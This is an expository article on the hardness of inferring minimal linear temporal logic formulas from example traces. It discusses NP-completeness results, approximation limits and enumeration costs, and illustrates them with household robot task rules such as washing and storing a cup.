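# Does the worst-case hardness of learning minimal temporal logic formulas limit the inference of human task rules?

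## The inference problem and the claim that it is hard

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating what must and must not happen over time. Amir Pnueli introduced it in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, and engineers now also use it to specify how robots should behave. Most uses start from a formula and check behaviour against it. In the inference problem, a program instead receives examples of good and bad behaviour and looks for a formula, usually the smallest, that tells them apart. Finding the smallest formula is NP-hard, which roughly means that nobody knows an algorithm that does it quickly on every input. It is less clear whether this hardness matters when inferring a person's rule for a task, because many people expect such rules to be short.

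### A household rule as a formula

Suppose someone wants a household robot to wash the cup, then put it away, and never enter the nursery. This rule can be written in LTL using three propositions, each of which is true or false at every time step: *wash* (the robot is washing the cup), *store* (the robot is putting the cup away) and *nursery* (the robot is in the nursery). A trace records one run of the robot as a sequence that gives the set of true propositions at each time step. In the trace ∅, {wash}, ∅, {store}, the robot washes the cup at the second step and puts it away at the fourth.

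LTL takes "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬) from ordinary logic and adds operators for time:

- F φ, "eventually φ", is true if φ is true now or at some later step. F store is true of the trace above, because of step 4.
- G φ, "always φ", is true if φ is true now and at every later step. G ¬nursery is true of the trace.
- X φ, "next φ", is true if there is a next step and φ is true there. At the start of the trace X wash is true and X store is false.
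- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", is true if ψ is true now or at some later step and φ is true at every step before that one. ¬store U wash is true of the trace, since the robot puts nothing away before it washes.

A trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at the first step. The operators look forward from whichever step they start at, so they can nest, and the household rule becomes

F(wash ∧ F store) ∧ G ¬nursery.

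The robot washes the cup at some step, puts it away at that step or a later one, and is never in the nursery.

Pnueli's logic describes runs that never end, so it suits operating systems better than chores. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo and Vardi, examined the same syntax over finite runs, a version known as LTLf. Some formulas have a different meaning in this version. On an endless run, G F store means that the robot puts the cup away infinitely often; on a finite run, it means only that the robot is putting the cup away at the last step. The "next" operator, X, is also affected. At the last step, X ¬nursery is false wherever the robot is, because there is no next step.

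The size of a formula is the number of operators and propositions in it, counted with repetition. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) uses this convention and gives F(a ∧ F b) as an example of size 5. The household rule has a part of this form for washing and storing, plus three symbols for G ¬nursery and one for the ∧ that joins the two parts, so its size is 9. Other papers count differently, so their sizes need converting before they are compared. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) counts a negated proposition as a single symbol, which reduces the size of the household rule to 8. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) counts distinct subformulas, so a repeated part is counted only once. The household rule still has size 9 under this convention, but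 (p U G q) ∨ F G q has size 6 instead of 8.

The English sentence does not determine the formula. A robot that puts the cup away dirty, takes it out again, washes it and puts it back satisfies F(wash ∧ F store). Someone who objects to the dirty cup on the shelf needs (¬store U wash) ∧ F store ∧ G ¬nursery, which has size 11. This formula combines the three kinds of requirement that Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021) use to build candidate rules in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*: conditions that must always hold, subtasks that the robot must complete, and orderings between subtasks. They say that many tasks made of several subtasks can be expressed this way, and one of their test cases is setting a dinner table.

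Neither version of the rule grows with the horizon, the number of steps in the trace. Subgoals do add to its size. A chain of r subgoals in order, F(x₁ ∧ F(x₂ ∧ …)), has size 3r − 1, or 29 for ten subgoals. A rule that specifies an exact delay also grows with the length of that delay. With the operators above, it takes a hundred nested X's to require that the robot store the cup exactly a hundred steps after washing it.

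### Why infer the rule at all

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, a 2026 survey, describes two ways to obtain a specification. A person can enter it directly, as a formula, in structured English or through a graphical interface, or a system can learn it from examples of good and possibly also bad behaviour. Learning from examples is for people like the user Roy and Huang imagine, who knows how a delivery robot should behave and can say whether a given run is acceptable, but cannot write temporal logic.

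Much work on learning from demonstrations infers a numerical reward. One reason to infer a formula instead is that the usual kind of reward depends only on the current state and action, while many rules depend on what happened earlier. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017), a robot on a grid must reach a recharging tile without touching lava and, if it has stepped in water, must visit a drying tile before it recharges. Whether it may recharge depends on whether it is wet, which its current tile does not show. A designer can add the history to the state, but in general the number of states then grows exponentially. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes the same problem for a related logic of real-valued signals, where satisfaction depends on the whole trace. This breaks an assumption behind most reinforcement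 learning (training agents by reward).

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also show that a learned reward can be brittle. On a simplified task, recharging while avoiding lava, a standard method learned a reward under which the agent behaved correctly. When they removed one recharging tile from the grid without changing the reward, the path with the highest reward ran through the lava. The rule "never touch lava" has no weights that a change to the grid could unbalance, and two rules can be combined with "and".

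A formula can still be used to train an agent. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018) pairs each formula with a number, which the agent receives as its reward when its trace so far satisfies the formula. People can also read a formula and check new runs against it. Shah and colleagues observe that an apprentice can tell whether somebody has done a task correctly long before being able to do it. They want a robot to have the same ability, partly because a system that can express its specification is more transparent about its objectives than one that only imitates.

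### The smallest separating formula

The input to the inference problem is a sample, a finite set of positive traces and a finite set of negative ones. For the household rule a very small sample might be:

| Label | Trace | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| positive | {wash}, {store} | washed the cup, then put it away |
| positive | ∅, {wash}, ∅, {store} | the same, with pauses |
| negative | {store}, {wash} | put the cup away, then washed it |
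| negative | {wash}, {nursery}, {store} | went through the nursery on the way |

A separating formula is true of every positive trace and false of every negative one. The household rule separates this sample. So does

(wash ∧ X store) ∨ (¬store ∧ ¬wash),

which has size 10 and is nearly worthless as a rule. It requires the robot either to wash at the first step and store at the second, or to do neither at the first step. A robot that starts in the nursery and stays there passes. The formula comes from a recipe that Neider and Gavran give to show that separation alone is easy: for each pair of a positive and a negative trace, find the first step where they differ, describe the difference, and join the descriptions with "and" and "or". In full LTL the recipe always yields a separating formula, provided that no trace carries both labels, but what it yields is a record of the sample. Neider and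 Gavran call this overfitting.

This is why the problem requires a small formula. Neider and Gavran add that people find small formulas easier to understand. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) accept some misclassified traces to keep the formula small. They argue that a larger formula might fit every trace but would be harder to understand and so less useful.

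*LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as a search problem: given positive and negative traces, return a separating formula of minimal size. There may be several such formulas with different meanings, and any of them is a correct answer. Complexity theorists work with a yes/no version, which Mascle and colleagues state with a size bound k: given the sample and k, is there a separating formula of size at most k? Anyone who can solve the search problem can answer this question by comparing the size of the formula found with k. Conversely, one can find the minimal size by trying k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the answer is yes. Neider and Gavran's exact learner works in much this way and extracts a formula from the first success.

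### What NP-hardness means

Checking a proposed formula is easy. For the household rule and the sample above, a program computes a truth value for each of the formula's 9 parts at each of the 11 steps in the four traces, 99 values in all. The value of the whole formula at the first step of each trace shows whether that trace satisfies it. Finding the formula is harder because the number of candidates grows exponentially with their size.

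NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check fast, meaning in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length (polynomial time). Here the proof is the separating formula itself. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Thousands of problems are NP-complete, nobody has found a fast algorithm for any of them, and most researchers believe that none exists, a belief written as P ≠ NP. An "NP-hard" problem meets the same condition but need not be in NP, so the term also covers search problems. Mascle and colleagues prove that the inference problem is NP-complete for many fragments of LTL, each of which restricts formulas to a chosen set of operators.

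If P ≠ NP, these worst-case results rule out an algorithm that is both always correct and always fast. An algorithm could still be fast on nearly every sample that anyone will collect. The satisfiability problem of propositional logic (SAT), which asks whether some assignment of true and false makes a given formula true, is also NP-complete. Neider and Gavran still build their learner on SAT solvers because modern solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables.

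A learner might also settle for a nearly minimal formula. An algorithm has approximation factor 2 if its result is never more than twice the minimal size, so if the smallest separating formula has size 9, the algorithm can return one of size at most 18. Allowing a modest factor makes some NP-hard problems easy, but not all.

### The argument that the hardness is harmless

One argument for not worrying about worst-case hardness is that people's rules for tasks are short, even when the tasks are long. The computation needed grows exponentially with the size of the formula, so a learner that tries small formulas first will reach a short rule before the search becomes too slow. Mascle and colleagues themselves say that plain enumeration "may still be suitable for small values of k". If both premises hold, an exact learner (one that guarantees a minimal formula whenever it finishes) can find the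 shortest fitting rule in practice, even if it is too slow on the contrived samples used in hardness proofs.

Both premises are partly empirical. A rule with a dozen subgoals and several exceptions may not count as short. The learner also has to evaluate every candidate on every trace, over many propositions and perhaps thousands of steps, so running time depends on more than the size of the formula.

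Even if the premises hold, they show only that the learner finds the shortest separating formula, which may not be the rule the person intended. The two differ in the household sample. The formula X(¬nursery U store) separates the traces with size 5, while the household rule has size 9. The shorter formula requires the robot to stay out of the nursery from the second step until it puts the cup away, but it doesn't require the robot to wash the cup. The trace ∅, {store}, {nursery}, in which the robot shelves a dirty cup and then enters the nursery, satisfies it. An exact learner given these four traces cannot return the household rule, because a smaller formula fits them.

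More traces would help if they distinguished the intended rule from other formulas that fit the labels. In Roy and Huang's delivery example, the intended rule is that a delivery follows every pickup, with no second pickup in between. In one run with a simulated user, their learner reaches a formula that fits every label so far but allows the second pickup. It drops that formula only when the user rejects a trace with two pickups in a row. Without a label on such a trace, the wrong formula would have continued to fit.

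Whether a learner recovers the intended rule, meaning that it returns an equivalent formula, therefore depends on which traces the sample contains and on the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one fitting formula to another. A preference for minimal size is one such bias. A heuristic learner, which does not guarantee minimality, may miss the shortest formula and still return the intended one. A proof that P = NP would remove the computational obstacle in principle, but it would not make the four household traces any less ambiguous.

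## Complexity theorems: which versions of the problem are hard

Anyone designing an inference program has to choose which operators its formulas may use, and some choices make the search much easier than others. Mascle and colleagues consider the five operators X, F, G, ∧ and ∨. Each subset of these defines a fragment, and the current version of their paper determines the complexity of all 32 fragments.

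Traces in this setting are finite, and each step carries exactly one letter from a set called the alphabet, as though exactly one proposition were true at a time. If the alphabet is fixed, a larger sample has more or longer traces but no new letters, whereas an alphabet that is part of the input can grow with the sample. For a robot, the difference is whether the list of basic facts that a rule might mention has a fixed length.

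### Four pairs of operators

With a fixed alphabet, the inference problem is NP-complete for every fragment that contains at least one of these pairs of operators: X with ∧, X with ∨, F with ∧, or G with ∨. It has a polynomial-time algorithm for every other fragment. In total, 19 fragments are hard and 13 are easy.

| Operators allowed | Fixed alphabet | Alphabet part of the input |
|---|---|---|
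| only F, G and X, or some of them | polynomial | polynomial |
| only ∧ and ∨, or one of them | polynomial | polynomial |
| G and ∧ | polynomial | polynomial |
| F and ∨ | polynomial | NP-complete |
| any set containing X with ∧, or X with ∨ | NP-complete, from two letters | NP-complete |
| any other set containing F with ∧, or G with ∨ | NP-complete, from three letters | NP-complete |

The easy fragments are easy because their formulas reduce to a few simple forms. Without ∧ and ∨, every useful formula is zero or more X's followed by a, F a, G a or F G a, for some letter a. On traces of 1,000 steps over five letters, there are about 20,000 of these, so a program can try them all. With ∧ and ∨ alone, a formula depends only on the first step. With G and ∧, the only useful formulas are a and G a, because two different letters never occur at the same step.

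Formulas built from F and ∨ are easy to learn because F distributes over ∨, so F(φ ∨ ψ) means the same as F φ ∨ F ψ. Any such formula therefore reduces to a disjunction of terms of the form a or F a, and a fixed alphabet allows only a fixed number of these disjunctions. F does not distribute over ∧. For example, F(wash ∧ F store) requires an order that F wash ∧ F store does not. Nested formulas can thus describe sequences, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. G distributes over ∧ but not over ∨. X distributes over both, but joining X-formulas with ∧ amounts to choosing a set of time steps to check, and a trace of ℓ steps has 2^ℓ such sets.

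A problem with many candidates can still be easy, because an algorithm might not need to try most of them. Mascle and colleagues use reductions from other NP-complete problems to show that an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

They also have to show that the problem is in NP, which is not obvious because the size bound k is written in binary. A bound of one million takes 20 digits, but a formula of that size takes a million symbols, which is too long for the short proof that NP requires. They solve this by proving that whenever a fragment contains a separating formula, it contains one whose size is at most polynomial in the size of the sample.

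F with ∧ is the most important pair of operators for household rules, because every rule of the form "do these subgoals in order" uses exactly these two, in a chain F(x₁ ∧ F(x₂ ∧ …)). Adding G ¬nursery does not help, because the larger fragment still contains the pair. A designer also cannot avoid the hardness by restricting the learner to an easy fragment, because no easy fragment can express even "wash the cup, then put it away".

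### A reduction on a small instance

A reduction translates a problem known to be hard into the problem under study, so that a fast algorithm for the second would give a fast algorithm for the first. Mascle and colleagues start from the hitting set problem, one of 21 problems that Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. Given a collection of sets, the aim is to find the smallest hitting set, which is a set that shares at least one element with each set in the collection. For the sets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, both {1, 3} and {2} are hitting sets, and {2} is the smallest.

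We can turn this into an inference problem by writing one positive trace for each set, with one step for each element. Step i has the letter aᵢ if i is in the set and b if it is not. The only negative trace has b at every step.

| Set | Label | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | positive | a₁ a₂ b |
| {2, 3} | positive | b a₂ a₃ |
| none | negative | b b b |

The formula F a₂ is true of both positive traces and false of the negative one. Its size is 2, and no formula of size 1 separates the sample, because a₁ is false of the second positive trace and b is true of the negative one. The hitting set {1, 3} also gives a separating formula, F(a₁ ∨ a₃), which has size 4.

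A hitting set with k elements gives a formula with one F, k letters and k − 1 occurrences of ∨, so its size is 2k. The reduction works only if no formula much smaller than this separates the traces. Suppose that a formula mentions none of the a-letters from one of the sets. At each position, that set's positive trace carries either an a-letter that the formula doesn't mention or b, which the negative trace also carries there. Since these formulas have no negation, any such formula that is true of the positive trace is also true of the negative trace. A separating formula must therefore mention at least one letter from every set, so its letters contain a hitting set. If the smallest hitting set has k elements, the formula needs at least k letters and k − 1 operators to join them.

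So the smallest separating formula has size 2k or 2k − 1. The size is 2k − 1, for example, when element 1 belongs to every set, because then the formula a₁ needs no F. In either case, halving the size and rounding up gives k. A fast exact learner would therefore solve the hitting set problem fast, and P would equal NP.

The smallest separating formula grows with the smallest hitting set. No two of the sets {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6} share an element, so a hitting set needs three elements, and the smallest separating formula is F(a₁ ∨ a₃ ∨ a₅) or one like it, of size 6. With a hundred disjoint pairs, the size is 200. The problem is easy when the sets are disjoint, but hard collections contain many overlapping sets, where an element that hits several of them may still not belong to a smallest hitting set.

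This construction hardly depends on time, because F ignores the order of the letters. The difficulty is in choosing which letters to mention. The construction also needs a new letter for each element, which is why F with ∨ is hard only when the alphabet can grow. And it works only if the learner can't use negation, since F ¬b would separate every such sample at size 3.

### Subgoals in order

For F with ∧, Mascle and colleagues again reduce from hitting set, but with one positive trace and many negative ones. The positive trace passes through every subgoal in order. Each set has a negative trace that skips that set's subgoals and passes through the rest.

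In a kitchen version of the same two sets, {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the robot fetches, washes, dries and stores a cup in the good run. One bad run skips washing and drying, and the other skips drying and storing. A chain of subgoals rejects a bad run if the run skips at least one of them, so the learner needs the shortest chain that rejects every bad run. Here that chain is F dry, because both bad runs skip drying. In general, if the smallest hitting set has k elements, the shortest chain has k subgoals and size 3k − 1.

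The problem stays hard even if the learner is told that the rule is a single chain. With only one positive trace, at least one of the fragment's smallest separating formulas is always a chain, so a learner that considers only chains still has to solve the hitting set problem.

This version needs a separate letter for every subgoal. With only three letters, the proof has to encode the sets in the lengths of repetitive blocks, which makes the samples much stranger. The positive trace has one block for each element. Within a block, a and b alternate, and a c comes before and after each block. In the negative trace for a given set, the blocks for that set's elements are one repetition shorter. Distinguishing the traces requires a formula that counts through a whole block.

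Mascle and colleagues illustrate this with the sets {2, 3} and {1, 3}, for which {3} is a hitting set. The positive trace has 76 steps, with twelve repetitions of ab in each block. By their general bounds, the smallest separating formula that uses F, G, ∧ and ∨ has a size between 60 and 95. Suppose a stands for washing a cup, b for storing it and c for entering the nursery. The good robot then washes and stores the cup twelve times in a row between visits to the nursery, while the bad robots sometimes do so only eleven times. It is hard to imagine anyone intending this as a rule for a chore.

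The hard samples for X with ∧ are just as artificial. The positive trace repeats the letter a, and each negative trace differs from it at certain steps. One negative trace differs only at the last step, so any separating formula must check that step, which makes even the smallest one longer than the traces.

These constructions differ in how they affect the argument that human rules are short. Over a fixed alphabet, the hard samples in these proofs have very long minimal formulas, so a person with a short rule would not produce them. With a growing alphabet, the formulas can be shorter. A checklist of ten subgoals, for example, is the same size whether the ten come from twenty candidates or two thousand. For any fixed number of subgoals, a program can still try every choice in polynomial time, but the polynomial's degree rises with that number.

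### Nearly minimal formulas

Learning formulas with X and ∧ becomes easy if they can be somewhat larger than the minimum. Mascle and colleagues give a fast algorithm that finds a formula at most three times the minimal size.

The algorithm works because of how formulas with X and ∧ grow. Such a formula checks that particular steps carry particular letters, and its size is the number of the last step it checks, plus 2 for each other step it checks. For example, a ∧ X X b checks steps 1 and 3 and has size 3 + 2 = 5. A simplified version of the algorithm tries L = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each L, it builds a formula that checks every step up to L at which all positive traces carry the same letter, and it stops as soon as this formula rejects every negative trace. The formula checks at most L steps, so its size is at most L + 2(L − 1) = 3L − 2. Any separating formula has to reach at least step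 L, because the algorithm would otherwise have stopped earlier, so the minimal size is at least L.

At each stage, the actual algorithm adds the step that rejects the most remaining negative traces. With n negative traces, its factor is at most the smaller of 3 and 1 + ln n. The logarithmic bound is smaller for up to seven negative traces. If P ≠ NP, there is some constant slightly above 1 that no fast algorithm can guarantee as a factor, so none can guarantee a result arbitrarily close to the minimum. The best possible constant is an open problem.

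In the 2021 conference version of the paper, Fijalkow and Lagarde claimed that log n was the best possible approximation factor for formulas with X and ∧. Mascle and colleagues now say that this was wrong. The old proof showed only that it is hard to minimise the number of steps a formula checks. The position of the last step checked also counts towards the formula's size, and is at least as large as the number of steps checked, so unnecessary checks can make the formula at most three times as long as it needs to be.

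The size of a chain of k subgoals, by contrast, is 3k − 1, which is nearly proportional to k, so a learner that returns twice as many subgoals as necessary returns a formula about twice as long as necessary. Dinur and Steurer proved in 2014 that set cover, which is equivalent to hitting set, is hard to approximate, and this hardness carries over to learning formulas with F and ∧. When the alphabet is part of the input and P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a formula within a factor of (1 − ε) ln n of the minimum size, where n is the number of negative traces and ε is any positive constant. This rules out every constant factor, although the bound grows slowly, with ln n about 4.6 for 100 negative traces and 6.9 for 1,000.

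That result limits what fast algorithms can achieve, but it doesn't show that any of them achieves a factor close to ln n. Mascle and colleagues know of no approximation guarantee for the hard fragments except one for X with ∧ and a similar one for X with ∨, where the factor depends on the size of the alphabet. The best factor a fast algorithm can achieve for chains could be much worse than logarithmic.

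The situation is known to be much worse for deterministic finite automata, which are machines with finitely many states that read a trace one step at a time and finally accept or reject it. In 1978 Gold proved that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a sample is NP-hard. Pitt and Warmuth strengthened this in 1993. If P ≠ NP and the smallest consistent automaton has s states, no fast algorithm can guarantee one with at most s² states, or any other fixed power of s.

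Mascle and colleagues present the switch from automata to logical formulas as one response to these results, since a search algorithm can use a formula's structure. So far, the lower bounds proved for LTL are all much weaker than the one for automata, which is consistent with this view. But there are few results of any kind for LTL, so it would be premature to conclude that small formulas are easier to approximate than small automata.

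### Any binary operator is enough

Bordais, Neider and Roy (2025) give a simpler classification in *The Complexity of Learning LTL, CTL and ATL Formulas*. They prove that the problem is NP-complete whenever formulas may contain any number of binary operators (those that join two formulas, such as ∧, ∨ and U). Putting a fixed limit on that number lowers the complexity of learning LTL formulas. They also prove the same NP-completeness result for CTL and ATL, two related logics that describe branching possibilities instead of single traces.

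The proofs are in a longer version, *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2024). It covers fourteen binary operators, ten from propositional logic and four temporal ones, including "until". Allowing any one of them makes the problem NP-hard, whichever of the unary operators ¬, X, F and G the learner may also use.

At first sight this contradicts the table of fragments, where ∧ and ∨ on their own are easy. The explanation is that the two papers study different problems:

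| | Mascle and colleagues | Bordais and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | finite | infinite, ending in a loop |
| What one step records | a single letter | a set of true propositions |
| Propositions or letters | fixed in most results | part of the input |
| Formula size | counts repetitions | counts distinct subformulas |
| Size bound k | binary | unary |

Writing a bound k in unary takes k symbols, like tally marks. The input is then at least as long as the proposed formula, so a program can check that formula in polynomial time, and the problem is therefore in NP. Bordais and colleagues argue that a unary bound is reasonable because a learner will usually have to write the formula out anyway.

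For ∨, the most important change is that several propositions can be true at the same step. This allows the hitting set problem to be encoded in a single step. In a simplified version of the construction, the sets {1, 2} and {2, 3} become two positive traces, one in which p₁ and p₂ are true at every step and one in which p₂ and p₃ are. No proposition is ever true in the negative trace. The formula p₂ separates the positive traces from the negative one. If the smallest hitting set has k elements, the smallest separating formula joins k propositions with ∨ and has size 2k − 1.

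Negation provides no shortcut here, unlike with F ¬b. Bordais and colleagues prove that if two traces differ only in certain propositions, any formula that separates them must contain at least one of those propositions. Each positive trace differs from the negative one only in the propositions of its own set, so a separating formula must contain a proposition from every set, whatever operators it uses.

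The simplified construction also works if every trace has a single step instead of infinitely many, and the minimal size is the same whether or not repetitions are counted. Finding the smallest formula is therefore NP-hard for finite traces and the full language, with negation and "until", as long as the number of propositions can grow. The hardness in this case comes from working out which of many recorded facts explain the labels, and has nothing to do with time. Any learner that looks for the smallest rule built from "and", "or" and "not" faces the same difficulty.

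A household robot might face the hardness that comes from a growing set of propositions, since its perception system could report hundreds of facts about a kitchen. Bordais and colleagues justify letting the set grow by arguing that a learner may not know beforehand which propositions will occur. If a designer has already narrowed the list to the five or ten that could matter, this source of hardness disappears, leaving the hardness over a fixed alphabet, where the samples are long and repetitive.

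### Cases outside the theorems

The classification by Mascle and colleagues is for formulas without negation, but for fragments without X that contain F with ∧, or G with ∨, the problem stays NP-hard when negation is allowed, even with three letters. This includes the language of the basic household rule, F(wash ∧ F store) ∧ G ¬nursery. The stricter rule, under which the robot must not store the cup before washing it, uses "until", and the paper leaves open the complexity of learning formulas with that operator. Small formulas with "until" can express a great deal, and it isn't clear whether a separating formula of polynomial size always exists, which the proof of membership in NP relies on. The result of Bordais and colleagues includes "until", but only for a growing set of propositions.

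Worst-case theorems don't establish how often hard samples occur, but their proofs show what some of them look like. These samples contain many negative traces. Many different small changes to the formula would reject each trace, and no choice is clearly best. A person labeling a robot's runs might produce a similar sample by accident, especially if the bad runs go wrong in many overlapping ways. Experiments are needed to find how large a sample must be before it is hard for solvers in practice.

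The theorems also apply only to learners that guarantee something about the size of the formula. Neider and Gavran's method for constructing a separating formula, for instance, runs in polynomial time. A heuristic learner can return a formula of size 12 when 9 would be enough without contradicting the theorems, provided that it doesn't guarantee a close approximation on every sample. In the kitchen example, the minimal answer is F dry. A learner that returned the longer chain "wash, then dry, then store" would fail at the task the theorems describe, but it might well have found the rule the person meant.

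## The cost of search when the rule is short and the trace is long

A robot may act for thousands of time steps, its sensors may report hundreds of facts, and a person may want it to do a dozen things in order. Each of these makes a task longer, but they affect the running time of an exact learner very differently. The differences are easy to calculate for the simplest exact learner, which tries every formula in order of size.

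### Trying every formula in order of size

Mascle and colleagues describe such a learner for formulas that use X, F, G, ∧ and ∨. For each formula, it keeps a table with a truth value for every step of every trace. It copies the tables for single letters from the traces and computes the others from the tables of smaller formulas. To fill in the table for F *store*, for example, it reads the table for *store* backwards from the end of each trace and enters "true" at the first true value and at every earlier step. Each new formula takes one pass through the sample, however large the formula is, because the tables for its parts already exist. The program stops at the first separating formula, which is minimal because the program has already tried all smaller ones.

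With n traces of at most ℓ steps, one pass takes time proportional to nℓ. To bound the number of formulas, Mascle and colleagues treat a formula of size k as a tree with k nodes, in which each node has at most two branches. There are at most 4^k such trees with up to k nodes. Each node carries one of s letters or one of five operators, which gives at most (s + 5)^k ways to label a tree. The running time is therefore at most proportional to

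(4s + 20)^k · n · ℓ,

plus a small term for reading the alphabet.

This bound grows linearly with the horizon ℓ, so traces of 10,000 steps take ten times as long as traces of 1,000 steps. It grows exponentially with the size of the formula. With five letters, the bound allows 40^5 formulas at size 5, or about 10^8, and 40^10 at size 10, or about 10^16. With 200 letters, it allows about 3.7 × 10^14 formulas at size 5.

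### Counting the formulas exactly

The bound is loose, because it also counts trees that are not formulas, such as one with a letter at a node where two branches meet. An exact count is not much harder. A formula of size k consists either of X, F or G in front of a formula of size k − 1, or of ∧ or ∨ between two formulas whose sizes add up to k − 1. If N(k) is the number of formulas of size exactly k, then N(1) = s, N(2) = 3s, and for larger k

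N(k) = 3N(k − 1) + 2[N(1)N(k − 2) + N(2)N(k − 3) + … + N(k − 2)N(1)].

For five letters, this gives 4,805 formulas of size up to 5, where the bound allows 10^8. It gives 126 million of size up to 10, where the bound allows 10^16. For 200 letters, it gives 69 million formulas of size up to 5.

As formulas get longer, each additional symbol multiplies the count by about 3 + 2√(2s), where s is the number of letters in the vocabulary. This factor is 9.3 for five letters and 43 for 200, compared with 40 and 820 in the bound. The square root appears because letters occur only at the leaves of a formula's syntax tree, and at most about half the nodes are leaves. A formula of size 5 contains at most three letters, so a larger vocabulary adds options in at most three places.

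The household rule also needs negation, and its stricter version needs "until". With both operators, there are about 19 million formulas of size up to 9 over the three propositions *wash*, *store* and *nursery*, and about 1.5 billion of size up to 11. If the traces are short enough for a program to build 100 million tables per second, it can check the 19 million formulas in about a fifth of a second and the 1.5 billion in about 15 seconds. For rules like these, NP-hardness is no obstacle to finding the smallest separating formula.

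Even the exact count includes many duplicates. F F store means the same as F store, and a ∧ b the same as b ∧ a. Bordais and Neider (2025), in *A framework for computing upper bounds in passive learning settings*, call enumeration the most efficient technique in practice and describe a version that enumerates the meanings of formulas instead of the formulas. On finite traces, a formula's table can serve as its meaning. If two formulas have the same table, either can replace the other inside a larger formula without changing any label, so the program needs to keep only the smaller one. The four household traces have 11 steps in total, so the 19 million formulas have at most 2^11 = 2,048 different tables.

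That saving shrinks as the sample grows. Twenty traces of 1,000 steps have 2^20,000 possible tables, so a program saves work mainly on formulas that are equivalent on every possible trace. Longer traces also take more memory. To search all formulas of size 10 over five letters, the program needs the tables of the 16 million smaller formulas. At one bit per truth value, those tables fill about 39 gigabytes for twenty traces of 1,000 steps, and a tenth of that for twenty traces of 100 steps.

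Bordais and Neider also use the number of meanings to decide when a search can stop. A fragment may contain no separating formula for a given sample, in which case plain enumeration would never end. But a smallest separating formula doesn't need two different parts with the same meaning, because one could replace the other. The number of different parts is therefore at most the number of possible meanings, and a search that has passed this size without finding a separating formula can stop. This limit is far too high to help find short rules quickly, but it guarantees that the search ends.

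### Time steps and subgoals

For many rules, a program can remove most of the time steps before the search begins. The truth value of a formula without X doesn't depend on how many times a step repeats in a row. If the robot spends 300 steps washing a cup and nothing else changes, the program can therefore merge them into one. A recording of 10,000 steps in which the recorded facts change 30 times shrinks to 31 steps. For rules about order and avoidance, search time depends on how often something relevant happens and hardly at all on how finely the recording divides time.

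Subgoals require much more search. A chain of r subgoals has size 3r − 1, so each further subgoal adds three symbols. The table gives the number of formulas up to that size that don't use negation or "until".

| Subgoals in order | Formula size | Bound, 5 letters | Exact count, 5 letters | Exact count, 200 letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1.0 × 10^8 | 4,805 | 6.9 × 10^7 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.6 × 10^12 | 2.0 × 10^6 | 1.5 × 10^12 |
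| 5 | 14 | 2.7 × 10^22 | 5.9 × 10^11 | 5.1 × 10^21 |
| 10 | 29 | 2.9 × 10^46 | about 10^26 | about 10^46 |

At 100 million tables per second, searching all formulas for a rule with five subgoals takes under two hours with five letters and 1.6 million years with 200. With ten subgoals, the search is infeasible with either vocabulary, even though most people would call a ten-step checklist a simple rule. Removing duplicates helps, but it would have to eliminate nearly all of the 10^26 candidates to make the search feasible.

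A learner that knows the rule is a chain doesn't have to search over operators. It only has to choose a letter for each of the r places, which leaves s^r candidates. Ten places and five letters give about 9.8 million chains, which a program can check in seconds. But a large vocabulary can still make the search very large. With 200 letters, there are 8 million chains of three subgoals, 3.2 × 10^11 of five and 10^23 of ten.

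A good run can narrow that choice too. When there is only one good run, some smallest formula with F and ∧ is a chain, and the proof by Mascle and colleagues also shows that the chain's letters occur in the run in the same order. The learner can therefore ignore every letter missing from the run. A run with twelve steps after merging has at most 4,095 subsequences to try, even if the alphabet has 200 letters. With 24 steps there are up to 16.8 million, and with 50 up to about 10^15. The saving depends on each step carrying a single letter. If a camera reports thirty true facts at every step, the learner has thirty options for each step that the chain uses.

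The sample also limits the length of the chain an exact learner returns. Suppose every bad run omits at least one subgoal and gets everything else right. A chain that contains one omitted subgoal from each bad run rejects them all, so the smallest chain has no more subgoals than there are bad runs. With three such runs, the search will be quick because the answer is short, but the learner cannot return all ten subgoals a person has in mind. That would require at least ten such runs.

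### Long formulas with few binary operators

Size alone is not always a good measure of difficulty. A rule with an exact delay of 100 steps between washing and storing, F(wash ∧ X…X store), has size 104. There are more than 10^97 formulas of up to that size over five propositions, but very few have just one binary operator, as this one does.

Bordais and colleagues consider learning with a fixed limit on the number of binary operators. If these operators are logical ones such as ∧ and ∨, and not "until", the problem is in logarithmic space. A program can then solve it with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, which is enough for a fixed number of counters and pointers into the traces. Every problem in this class also has a polynomial-time algorithm.

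The proof simplifies the stretches of unary operators between the binary ones. On infinite traces, F X φ is equivalent to X F φ, F F φ to F φ, and F G F φ to G F φ. With a few more such equivalences, every stretch reduces to some number of X's, then at most one of F, G, F G and G F, then possibly a negation. The number of such stretches of length up to k grows in proportion to k. A formula with b binary operators has at most 2b + 1 places for a stretch and b + 1 places for a proposition, if no subformula is shared. For fixed b, the number of formulas to try is therefore polynomial in k and the number of propositions. The program tries them one at a time and evaluates each with a fixed number of pointers.

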